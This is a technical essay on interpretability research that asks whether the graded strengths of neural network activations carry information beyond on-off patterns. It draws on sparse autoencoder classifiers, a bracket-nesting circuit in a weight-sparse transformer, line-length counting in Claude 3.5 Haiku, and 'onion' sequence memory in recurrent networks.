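Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used SAEs for three Gemma 2 language models to classify texts, for example as toxic or not. They added up each latent's strengths across all the tokens of a text, then replaced totals above 1 with 1 and all other totals with 0. A linear classifier trained on these ones and zeros generally did better than one trained on the model's own activations at the last token and one trained on word frequencies.

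In response to that work, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried binarising in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and it made their classifiers worse. The two setups differ in several ways.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Mainly safety tasks, such as toxic text and unsafe requests | 60 varied yes-or-no datasets |
| Latents used | All 16,000 to 131,000 | The 128 that differ most between classes |
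| Combined over tokens by | Sum | Maximum |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier | Logistic regression, penalty on squared weights | Logistic regression, penalty on absolute weights |
| Score | F1 | Chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one |

The results conflict less than they appear to. In some runs, Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token before adding them up. Binarising these latents could lower the score, and keeping their strengths sometimes worked slightly better than binarising all the latents. The paper's main claim is that binarised latents beat last-token activations and word frequencies, not that they always beat graded latents.

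Much of that advantage may come from reading the whole text. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, graded latents from the last token alone beat ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the text raised the share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers could also use every token. Gallifant and colleagues compared whole-text latents only with last-token activations, and even then the latents did not consistently lead. On toxic text in several languages, the binarised latents scored from 0.013 below to 0.014 above the activations, depending on the model, the layer and whether the texts had been translated.

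### Thresholds on sums and on maxima

Binarising may have hurt in only one study because the teams combined tokens differently. The earlier study summed each latent's activations across tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum, although they describe their procedure as following the earlier one. Suppose that a latent fires with strength 2 on one token of a short text and on ten tokens of a long one. Its sums are 2 and 20, but its maximum is 2 in both. Thresholding the maximum discards only strength, whereas thresholding the sum also discards text length and repetition, which a classifier may be better off without.

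The bits are less informative for long texts under either method. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens, independently and always with a strength above 1, its bit is 1 for 63% of 100-token texts and nearly all 1,000-token texts, though its maximum strength still varies between those texts. Prompts in the larger collection of datasets ran up to 1,024 tokens, whereas several of Gallifant and colleagues' datasets consist of short texts such as tweets and banking queries.

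The number of latents probably matters too. With tens of thousands of latents, others can make up for the information lost when one is reduced to a bit, but a classifier with 128 has fewer to compensate. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose those 128 by how far their average strengths differed between the classes. A latent with a strength of 5 in one class and 20 in the other ranks highly, yet its bit is 1 in both. If they also used the graded strengths to choose latents for the binarised runs, they favoured latents that binarising would damage.

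Binarising also puts all latents on one scale. Both classifiers penalise large weights, so latents with large strengths have an advantage unless the researcher rescales them first. This advantage could matter more when there are many latents. In Gallifant and colleagues' results, scores fell as SAEs got wider, most steeply for graded latents.

Comparing sums and maxima, with and without binarising, on the same texts and latents would separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the studies support only the conclusion that on-off latents are often enough to classify text when there are many of them, and that strengths can help when there are few.

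A fixed threshold also affects latents unequally. One latent that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, which responds to ungrammatical text, reached strengths of 14 to 23 on its top examples, so a threshold of 1 would remove only its weakest firings. The same threshold would remove almost every firing of a latent that rarely exceeds 1. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) instead sets each latent's threshold at its own mean activation on the training images.

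The resulting bits can be used to score how coherent a latent is. For pairs of images that activate the latent, the number of latents active in both images is divided by the number active in at least one. With SAEs trained on the vision model DINOv3, these scores had a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations with an established measure that compares the images using a model's graded representations of them. The set of active latents therefore contains much of the information needed to tell whether a latent responds to similar images, though the thresholds for counting latents as active depend on their strengths.

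### How coarse the strengths can be

Strengths can be stored at many levels of precision between exact values and a single bit. Ayonrinde and colleagues assumed 7 bits per strength in their GPT-2 calculation, but they measured the precision needed in a smaller case, using SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They allowed a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero strength to about 5 bits, or 32 levels, changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, less than 1% of the allowance.

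We can roughly estimate the effect of using fewer bits. If the levels are evenly spaced at a distance $\Delta$, rounding adds an average squared error of $\Delta^2/12$ to each strength. Removing one bit doubles $\Delta$, which quadruples this error. Starting from 0.0001 at 5 bits, the added error would be 0.0016 at 3 bits, 0.0064 at 2 bits and 0.026 at 1 bit, which exceeds the whole allowance. The formula becomes unreliable with so few levels, and better-placed levels would lower the error. Still, the estimate suggests that these SAEs need several levels of strength but not fine precision. The number of levels may not carry over to language models, because these SAEs reconstruct pixels rather than a language model's activations.

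### Averaging and refitting strengths

Classification and reconstruction don't show whether a language model uses the strengths. A more direct test would keep the same latents active, set each one to its average strength when active, and feed the reconstruction back into the model.

The reconstruction error from averaging depends on how much the strengths vary. Suppose that a latent's strength has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when it is on, and that its direction has length one and is at right angles to the others. Averaging its strength adds an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, while removing the latent adds $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Averaging therefore loses a fraction

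$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

of what the latent contributes. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that is about 1%. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it is half.

An ordinary SAE's strengths may be a poor starting point for this test, because its sparsity penalty shrinks them and so makes their averages too small as well. To correct this, one can refit the strengths for each input, keeping the set $A$ of active latents and their directions $d_j$ and choosing the strengths $s_j$ that minimise

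$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_{j \in A} s_j d_j \Big\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $b$ is the SAE's constant term. Refitting shows how much of the SAE's error comes from badly estimated strengths. It doesn't test whether strengths are necessary, because it replaces them with better ones. Averaging the refitted strengths would then test that.

How the language model's loss is scored matters too. A common scale assigns 0% to the loss with the activations replaced by zeros and 100% to the original loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% on this scale, but the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.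 An experiment with averaged strengths should therefore compare the loss with that of the same SAE with its strengths intact.

### Splitting the effect of removing a latent

Researchers can also estimate the role of strength by breaking down the effect of removing a latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used gradients to predict how removing a latent in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 would change the probability of the right answer. The predictions got the direction of the change right for 91–97% of the removals that had any effect.

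In one example, Gemma 2 completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method for finding relevant latents ranked one latent first and another 23rd. Removing the first changed the activations four times as much as removing the other, but it hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. A latent's strength is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know how sensitive the output is to that latent.

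For simplicity, consider a latent at a single token. Let $z$ be its strength and $g$ the change in the output per unit of strength. Removing the latent changes the output by about $-zg$. The size of the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[zg] = \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(z, g).$$

The product of averages is the effect predicted from the latent's mean strength and the output's mean sensitivity. The covariance is the part that arises because strength and sensitivity vary together across prompts.

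It is tempting to read the covariance as the part of the effect that depends on graded strength. But Guo and colleagues average over all prompts with the same task, answer and length, including those on which the latent is off. They even give the removal of a rarely firing latent as a typical case of this covariance. If the latent is on for a share $p$ of prompts, with mean strength $\mu$ when on, then

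$$\mathrm{Cov}(z, g) = p\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, g \mid \text{on}) \;+\; p(1-p)\,\mu\,(\bar g_{\text{on}} - \bar g_{\text{off}}),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{on}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{off}}$ are the average sensitivities when the latent is on and off. The term with $\bar g_{\text{on}} - \bar g_{\text{off}}$ can be large even if the latent's strength never varies.

Suppose a latent is on for 10% of prompts. When it is on, its strength is always 2 and the output's sensitivity to it is 3. When it is off, both are 0. Its average effect is $0.1 \times 2 \times 3 = 0.6$. The mean strength over all prompts is 0.2 and the mean sensitivity is 0.3, so their product is only 0.06. The covariance between strength and sensitivity makes up the other 90% of the effect, even though the latent is purely on-off.

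The covariance among prompts where the latent is on, $\mathrm{Cov}(z, g \mid \text{on})$, measures the contribution of strength. Multiplying it by $p$ gives the first-order estimate of the average change from setting the latent to its mean strength whenever it fires. The gradients that Guo and colleagues compute are enough to estimate this covariance, but their evaluation groups contain at most 11 prompts each, so a rare latent would be on for very few prompts in a group. Positive and negative changes could also cancel in the average, so the typical size of the change on individual prompts is also worth reporting.

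### Weak firings and interference

In a language model, nobody knows the true strength of a feature, or even which features exist. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. It uses 16,384 features, each with a direction in a 768-dimensional space. An activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. On average, 34 features are active at a time. When active, features have mean strengths between 4 and 5, with a standard deviation typically around 0.5, so by default they are close to on-off, apart from some extra variation in features whose strength depends on that of a broader feature.

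In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At high values, every kind of SAE reconstructed the activations less well and detected when features were active less accurately, as measured by F1, but the SAEs' directions matched the true ones more closely. They suggest that large variations make a direction stand out more, while weak firings become hard to tell from interference between features.

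The interference comes from having more features than dimensions. Because 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions, each active feature contributes a little along the directions of others. If a detector for feature $i$ measures the activation along its direction $d_i$, it gets

$$c_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, ignoring the constant. The sum is the interference. For random directions, its standard deviation is about the length of the activation vector divided by $\sqrt{768}$. The vectors have an average length of 28, so this is about 1.

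A feature firing at 4.5 is well above this noise, but one firing at 1 looks like ordinary interference. Lowering the threshold to catch it would cause many false firings. With a threshold of 2, an inactive feature's detector would fire about 2.3% of the time. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, that is more than 90 false firings per input, while the SAEs in this experiment were meant to have only 25 active latents per input. A threshold between 3 and 4 removes nearly all the false firings, but it also removes every real firing below the threshold.

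With a standard deviation of 10, many more firings are weak. The benchmark draws each strength from a bell curve and sets negative values to zero. For a mean of 4.5, about a third of the draws are negative. The benchmark still counts the feature as active in these cases, although it adds nothing to the activation. No detector could find these firings, and they may account for part of the fall in F1. About another 15% of firings have strengths between 0 and 4. The strong firings are also stronger than before, which roughly doubles the interference.

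(Interference isn't the only reason SAEs miss features. In the default setting, the best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.)

Interference could also explain latents like the one that fires strongly on Python documentation and weakly on unrelated text. The weak activations could come from whichever other features are active rather than from a second meaning, and a reader looking at those passages would then find no common theme. Results from top-$k$ SAEs, which set small activations to zero, are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues described each latent by a set of short token patterns and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions caught over 1.5 times as many of a latent's firings for top-$k$ SAEs as for ordinary SAEs, with only slightly more false alarms.

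If weak activations are mostly interference, removing them makes latents cleaner and loses little information. That is a reason to use a threshold, but not to set everything above it to 1. In the synthetic data, the difference between a latent firing at 5 and firing at 20 is real, and an SAE that discarded it would reconstruct the model's activations less accurately.

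## Counting in two language models

In synthetic data, strengths matter because researchers put them there. Two studies from late 2025 found that trained language models also represent quantities, and traced how later parts of each model use them. In a small model from OpenAI, the strength of a single unit represents how deeply a list is nested. In a much larger model from Anthropic, a group of latents represents the length of a line of text, with each latent active over part of the range of lengths.

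### A transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit reads from and writes to only a few others, so a person can trace a computation by following the connections.

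The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each task, using a learned search to remove as many nodes as possible. A node is a single unit or a single channel (one number in a list that passes between components), and they removed it by fixing it at its average value over the training data. At equal loss, these models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

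### Nesting depth as a strength

In one task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues traced this computation in three steps.

Each open bracket in the text writes a signal to a few channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 then collects these signals. Attention normally favours the positions whose keys best match the current query, but this head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so every position matches equally well. The head therefore takes a plain average over the text so far. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens are open brackets and each contributes $v$, the result is

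$$h = v\,\frac{b}{n}.$$

The head writes $h$ to one channel of the residual stream, number 1249, whose strength stands for the nesting depth.

In layer 4, another head turns this strength into something close to a yes or no. It uses $h$ as its query, so a deeper list produces a higher match score $s$. The head also has an attention sink, a fixed score $S$ that competes with the text for attention. If we treat the text as a single position, its share of the attention is

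$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{S-s}}.$$

The share is 0.7% when $s$ is five below $S$ and 99.3% when $s$ is five above. Only nested lists raise $s$ above the sink's score $S$, and the head then raises the probability of `]]`.

Averaging over tokens can make the model miscount open brackets in long lists. Suppose the switch happens at $h = 0.15v$. In ten tokens, one open bracket gives $0.1v$ and two give $0.2v$, so the model closes both lists correctly. But two open brackets in 20 tokens also give $0.1v$, so the model should treat the longer nested list as flat.

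Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model. As they lengthened a nested list towards 70 elements, the strength of channel 1249 fell from over 0.25 to around 0.1, and the model began closing the list with one bracket instead of two. A stray open bracket in a comment above a flat list could cause the opposite error. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on the long lists. They may use the same kind of average, but a behavioural failure alone can't establish that.

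This is strong evidence that the magnitude matters, because it comes from natural activations and a prediction made in advance. It also shows that "nesting depth" is only an approximate label, because the channel holds the share of tokens that are open brackets, which tracks depth when the texts have similar lengths.

(The full model has some redundancy that the three steps leave out. Attention in layer 3 writes a closely correlated signal to the same channel. Gao and colleagues removed it for simplicity and scaled up the signal from layer 2 to compensate, a correction that matters when the next step compares a strength with a threshold.)

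### Giving every node two values

Gao and colleagues then tested how much of each circuit would still work without graded activations. They restricted each node to two values of its own. Activations below the midpoint between the two became the lower value, and all others became the higher one. To choose the starting values, they tried splitting each node's range a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, averaged the activations on each side, and kept the averages from the split that harmed performance least. During training, they gradually shifted each node from its original activations to the two values.

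This test is less demanding than most of those on image classifiers, because each node has its own pair of values, which avoids the problem with using a single constant for a whole layer, and neither value has to be zero. Allowing two nonzero values helps with nodes whose sign matters. In the circuit for closing strings, for example, one channel is positive inside double quotation marks and negative inside single ones. Two values are enough to choose the right mark, even though the channel has a third state, near zero, outside strings.

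Gao and colleagues report that they could often but not always binarise a task. Every circuit had a loss of 0.15 before binarising. Afterwards, the average loss over tasks was between roughly 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the model. If the loss counts only the two candidate answers, 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer, 0.25 to 78% and 0.50 to 61%, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Results for individual tasks could differ widely from these averages. If 16 of the 20 tasks stayed at 0.15 and the other four rose to 0.69, the average would be 0.26.

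Models with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero weights tended to binarise better, though the results were noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also helped, but it made the circuits larger. So the smallest circuits were not the closest to on-off computation.

One possible reason is that, as Gao and colleagues point out, sparse weights make a model less likely to spread a concept over several channels. If a single channel has to represent a quantity, it can only do so through the magnitude of its activation. In a model with more connections, several units could each mark a different level, much as doubling the width of a binary image classifier made up for its missing magnitudes. Nobody has checked whether this happens in these models.

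### Keys that grow with position

The bracket channel has three meaningful levels: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. A two-valued version has to merge two of them. This need not hurt performance on the bracket task, because every prompt ends inside a list and a threshold between flat and nested would give the answer. The level for text outside a list matters when the model's output depends on whether there is a list to close.

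Some other nodes have no separate levels. Gao and colleagues found attention keys that grow steadily through the text, which makes a head favour recent tokens. Suppose the query is 2, an earlier token has a key of 1.0, and a later token has a key of 1.5. Their scores are 2 and 3. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the later token gets $e^{3-2} \approx 2.7$ times as much. With only two possible keys, the head could favour a later part of the text over an earlier part, but it would give all the tokens within each part the same attention.

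In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on English stories and found a circuit that seems to use such keys to tell questions from statements. Here the keys give earlier tokens more attention. Words like "do" add to the total and pronouns subtract from it, so word order determines its sign. If the earlier word gets 60% of the attention and the later one 40%, "do you" gives $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and "you do" gives $-0.2$. With equal weights, both would give zero. Drori suspects this account is incomplete, because the keys only roughly decrease with position.

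### Activations with the same meaning

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends the swap test from a single unit to a whole explanation. Researchers state which property each part of the network represents, then swap that part's activations between inputs that agree on the property.

In the worked example, one unit supposedly represents whether the first number in the input is above 3, so its activation on an input beginning with 8 should work equally well when swapped into a run on an input beginning with 5. The method makes many such swaps at once and replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with ones from random inputs.

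Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The broadest claim, that three particular attention heads pass on the important information, preserved 93% of performance. This fell to 84% when the researchers added the claim that one of these heads depends only on whether the nesting depth at each position, counted from the right, is negative. It fell to 72% when they added claims about the other two heads. Treating depth as a yes-or-no property may cause some of the loss, but missing connections could also explain it. One of the researchers later admitted being unsure what such percentages mean.

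Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. They cite the binarisation results as evidence that activations with the same meaning are interchangeable for some tasks but "by no means uniformly". But binarisation is a slightly different test. A node with three distinct activation levels would fail it and could still pass causal scrubbing, as long as the explanation included all three.

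An explanation of the bracket channel with three named levels would still fail the swap test. A short nested list might give $0.2v$ and a long one $0.1v$. Both are "nested", but replacing the short list's value with the long list's would make the model close the short list with a single bracket. To pass, the explanation has to cover the channel's strength, which measures the share of open brackets.

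Drori showed that searching for a small circuit can produce one that the original model doesn't use. One search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. In another circuit, a head attended equally to all tokens, whereas the same head in the complete model focused on the name. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros rather than averages, which may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues binarised circuits rather than complete models, so their results may partly reflect how the search built the circuits. The finding about long lists doesn't have this weakness, because the complete model made the predicted mistake.

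### Ten latents for the length of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, has to count characters when it continues text with a fixed line width. It receives tokens without their lengths, so it must compute how many characters are on the current line, compare that with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how it does this. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

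The analysis began with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of latents for several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents track the number of characters on the line. Each latent's activation rises and falls over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and these ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts, two neighbouring latents are active.

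Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 average vectors lie along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, and six directions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each latent's direction.

For a count $c$ between the peaks of two neighbouring latents, the reconstruction is approximately

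$$x(c) \approx b + f_1(c)\,d_1 + f_2(c)\,d_2,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the latents' directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their strengths. The active set picks out a stretch of the curve, and the relative strengths place the count within it.

For example, suppose that the latents peak at 40 and 60, that their directions are at right angles, and that between the peaks one strength falls like a cosine while the other rises like a sine. The strengths are 0.92 and 0.38 at a count of 45, and 0.38 and 0.92 at 55. Both latents are on at both counts, so the on-off pattern is the same and only the ratio of the strengths distinguishes the counts. Doubling both strengths would not change the ratio. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the overall size of the strengths as the model's confidence in its estimate, but they did not study how the model handles uncertainty.

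### How much the strengths add

The on-off pattern alone would preserve the count only approximately. If exactly two neighbouring latents were on at every count, ten latents would produce nine patterns, each covering about 17 of the 150 counts. If the patterns alternated between one active latent and two, with none active at the start of the line, there would be 20 patterns, each covering 7.5 counts. Guessing the middle of a stretch of width $w$ gives a typical error of $w/\sqrt{12}$, which is 4.8 characters in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

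The smooth curve comes from averages over many tokens, and on single tokens the count is noisy. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters. If the errors are independent, discarding the strengths would raise this to between 5.5 and 7 characters. The real ranges are uneven, which would make the estimate from the on-off pattern somewhat less accurate. The strengths refine the count, but the active set carries most of the information at this early stage. The strengths may matter more in later layers, which sharpen the estimate.

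Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with interventions that the model uses the curve. When they removed the directions that contain it from an early layer, the loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example, by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

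They did this for the final token in three neighbouring early layers and shifted the count at the preceding token to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed the model's decision about the line break.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a small transformer trained on line breaks. Removing the counting directions had no effect early in training, but it did more damage as the curve formed.

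Both kinds of intervention change which latents are active and how strong they are at the same time, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Setting each active latent to its average strength would separate them.

### Why the model uses a curve

A linear probe predicts the count well, explaining 98.5% of its variance. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why storing the count as a single strength, as the smaller model does with its brackets, would work badly here.

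Neighbouring counts along a single direction must differ in strength by more than the noise, so representing 150 counts this way would require the largest strength to be much larger than the smallest. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each component uses it, which brings large values closer together. If the counts lie on a curve through several dimensions instead, their vectors can all have similar lengths and still point in different directions.

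The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. If the model represented each quantity as a single strength, the head would compute the product of the two numbers. A count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 14 with a width of 150 both give 2,100, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 136.

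On a circle, the comparison works. Put count $c$ at angle $\alpha c$ and width $k$ at angle $\alpha k$, and let the head turn the count's vector forward by $\alpha\varepsilon$. The match is then

$$\cos\big(\alpha(k - c - \varepsilon)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn it in this way, so that they attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets, and their sum separates all the distances near the end of the line.

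The curve still depends heavily on individual strengths. In the first layer, each of the important counting heads writes along almost a single direction, with a strength that depends on the count. The curve appears only when the outputs of several heads are added together. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The last step turns graded quantities into a decision, as the attention sink does in the bracket circuit. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations ranks a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time. The model also has latents that activate only when the next word is too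 long, and an on-off description of these latents is nearly complete.

Someone who looked only at examples of text could easily miss the counting. Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after plotting their activations on text with known widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar hill-shaped responses in the sparse autoencoders of open models, and reported that automatically written labels often missed the latents' role in counting.

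### The price of an on-off description

Both models could in principle count with on-off units. The number of units needed depends on how precise the count must be and on what each unit represents. Each unit could switch on at its own threshold and stay on for higher counts, cover one range of counts (as Haiku's latents do), or hold one binary digit of the count.

| Levels to distinguish | One threshold per unit | One range per unit | One binary digit per unit |
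|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 150 | 149 | 75 | 8 |

Replacing the strength of the bracket channel with on-off units takes very few extra units, because the channel has only three levels. Counting exactly with ranges takes 75 units for a line of 150 characters, instead of ten graded ones. Binary digits need far fewer on-off units, but the unit for the last digit is on at every other count, and the others also switch on and off at regular intervals. Such units would be as hard to describe as the latents of a binary sparse autoencoder that splits one quantity into digits.

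A single graded unit avoids the need for extra units only if later parts of the network can distinguish its strengths. That works for three levels of nesting, but even then a long list can cause one level to be mistaken for another. Haiku combines a modest number of latents with graded strengths in between. Training a larger dictionary of latents doesn't seem to replace those strengths with finer patterns. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, although some ranges split into several latents that respond to different line widths.

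## Sequence memory stored by strength in recurrent networks

In both of those language models, strength represents a quantity, such as bracket depth or line length, but it can also record the order of a list. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that store a whole sequence in one vector by giving each position its own scale.

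### Repeating a list from memory

The networks read one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker that ends the list. They must then output the same tokens in the same order. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length vector called its state. When the marker arrives, the state is the network's only record of the list. While answering, the network receives each token it outputs as its next input.

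The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state $h$ by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is a candidate state computed from the new token and the old state, and $z_t$ is the update gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. This gate is graded, unlike a ReLU gate, so a value of 0.1 keeps nine tenths of the old state and adds one tenth of the candidate.

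Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 units. Those with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, and those with 128 or more repeated practically all of them.

### Separate subspaces for tokens or pairs

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a set of directions in the state reserved for that position. If so, replacing the second position's part of the state with the same part from another sequence would change only the second token of the output. Csordás and colleagues searched for such subspaces by freezing the network, training a rotation of its state, and assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position.

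The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output, because after producing "c" it can look for a stored pair that begins with "c" and output the other member. (A list with repeated tokens would need some further mechanism.)

Neither hypothesis explained the smallest networks. The third hypothesis came from examining the update gates. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different times, which froze those units' values. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state more weakly than the one before.

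### Layers at different scales

Under the third hypothesis, the state is a weighted sum of token directions,

$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e_{i_j},$$

where $e_{i_j}$ is the direction of the token at position $j$ and $s_j$ is that position's scale. Suppose that the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, that the sequence is b, c, a, and that the three directions are at right angles. The network outputs the strongest token, receives it back as input and subtracts it at the current scale.

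| Step | Strengths of a, b and c | Output | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01, 1, 0.1 | b | 1 × b |
| 2 | 0.01, 0, 0.1 | c | 0.1 × c |
| 3 | 0.01, 0, 0 | a | 0.01 × a |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because removing one layer exposes the next. It also works when an item repeats. The sequence b, a, b gives "b" a strength of 1.01. Subtracting 1 for the first "b" leaves 0.01, which is less than the 0.1 for "a", so the second "b" comes out last.

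The scales have to shrink fast enough that a repeated later token doesn't become stronger than an earlier one. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the one before, starting from 1, and the sequence is "c" followed by a long run of "b", then "c" has strength 1 and the strength of "b" approaches $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This stays below the strength of "c" only if $\gamma$ is at most one half. Csordás and colleagues built a simple model that works this way, with $\gamma = 0.4$, and it repeated every test sequence correctly in all five training runs.

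### Editing the stored sequence

To test the hypothesis on the trained GRUs, they tried to change the token at position $j$ by adding

$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

to the state. They learned the token directions and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ while keeping the network frozen. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence, in percent.

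| Units | Ordinary accuracy | Swapping position subspaces | Swapping pair subspaces | Layered edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the layered edit works at 48 and 64 units. The paper's introduction says that networks with 128 units already have a subspace for each position, but the table doesn't support that. At 128 and 256 units, subspaces for pairs fit much better, and subspaces for single positions work reliably only from 512. (The single-position test is somewhat harder, because it changes about half of the tokens at once, but that can't explain a score of 1%.)

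Probing the state directly supports this. With 64 units, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time, a small nonlinear network 4%, and a probe that removes one layer after another 97%.

### What an on-off list loses

A list of the token directions present in the state is the same for the sequences b, c, a and a, b, c. Nine different tokens can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the list omits about 18 of the 44 bits needed to specify the sequence. In a layered state, this missing information is entirely in the strengths of the directions.

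The same problem arises whenever a task depends on order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the internal vectors of networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. The networks performed poorly with vectors built from an unordered list of the letters, but almost perfectly with vectors that combined each letter with its position. The unordered list was enough for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

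One could still use an on-off description by choosing different features, such as "b in second place". With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 270 such token-position pairs, each either present or absent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built substitute states from these pairs for several kinds of recurrent network with 256 units, including GRUs. With the substitutes in place of their own states, the networks produced the right output 99.97% of the time on average.

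In a purely layered code, however, "b in first place" and "b in second place" have the same direction and differ only in length. No unit that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the state can detect "b in second place". To see why, let $w_b$ and $w_x$ be the scores such a unit gives to "b" and to some other token "x" at full strength. With scales of 1 and 0.1, the sequence x, b must score higher than b, x, so

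$$w_x + 0.1\,w_b > w_b + 0.1\,w_x,$$

which means $w_x > w_b$. But x, b must also score higher than x, x, which means $w_b > w_x$. Both can't be true. An ordinary sparse autoencoder detects its latents in just this way, so it could report that "b" is present, but it would need the latent's strength to say where.

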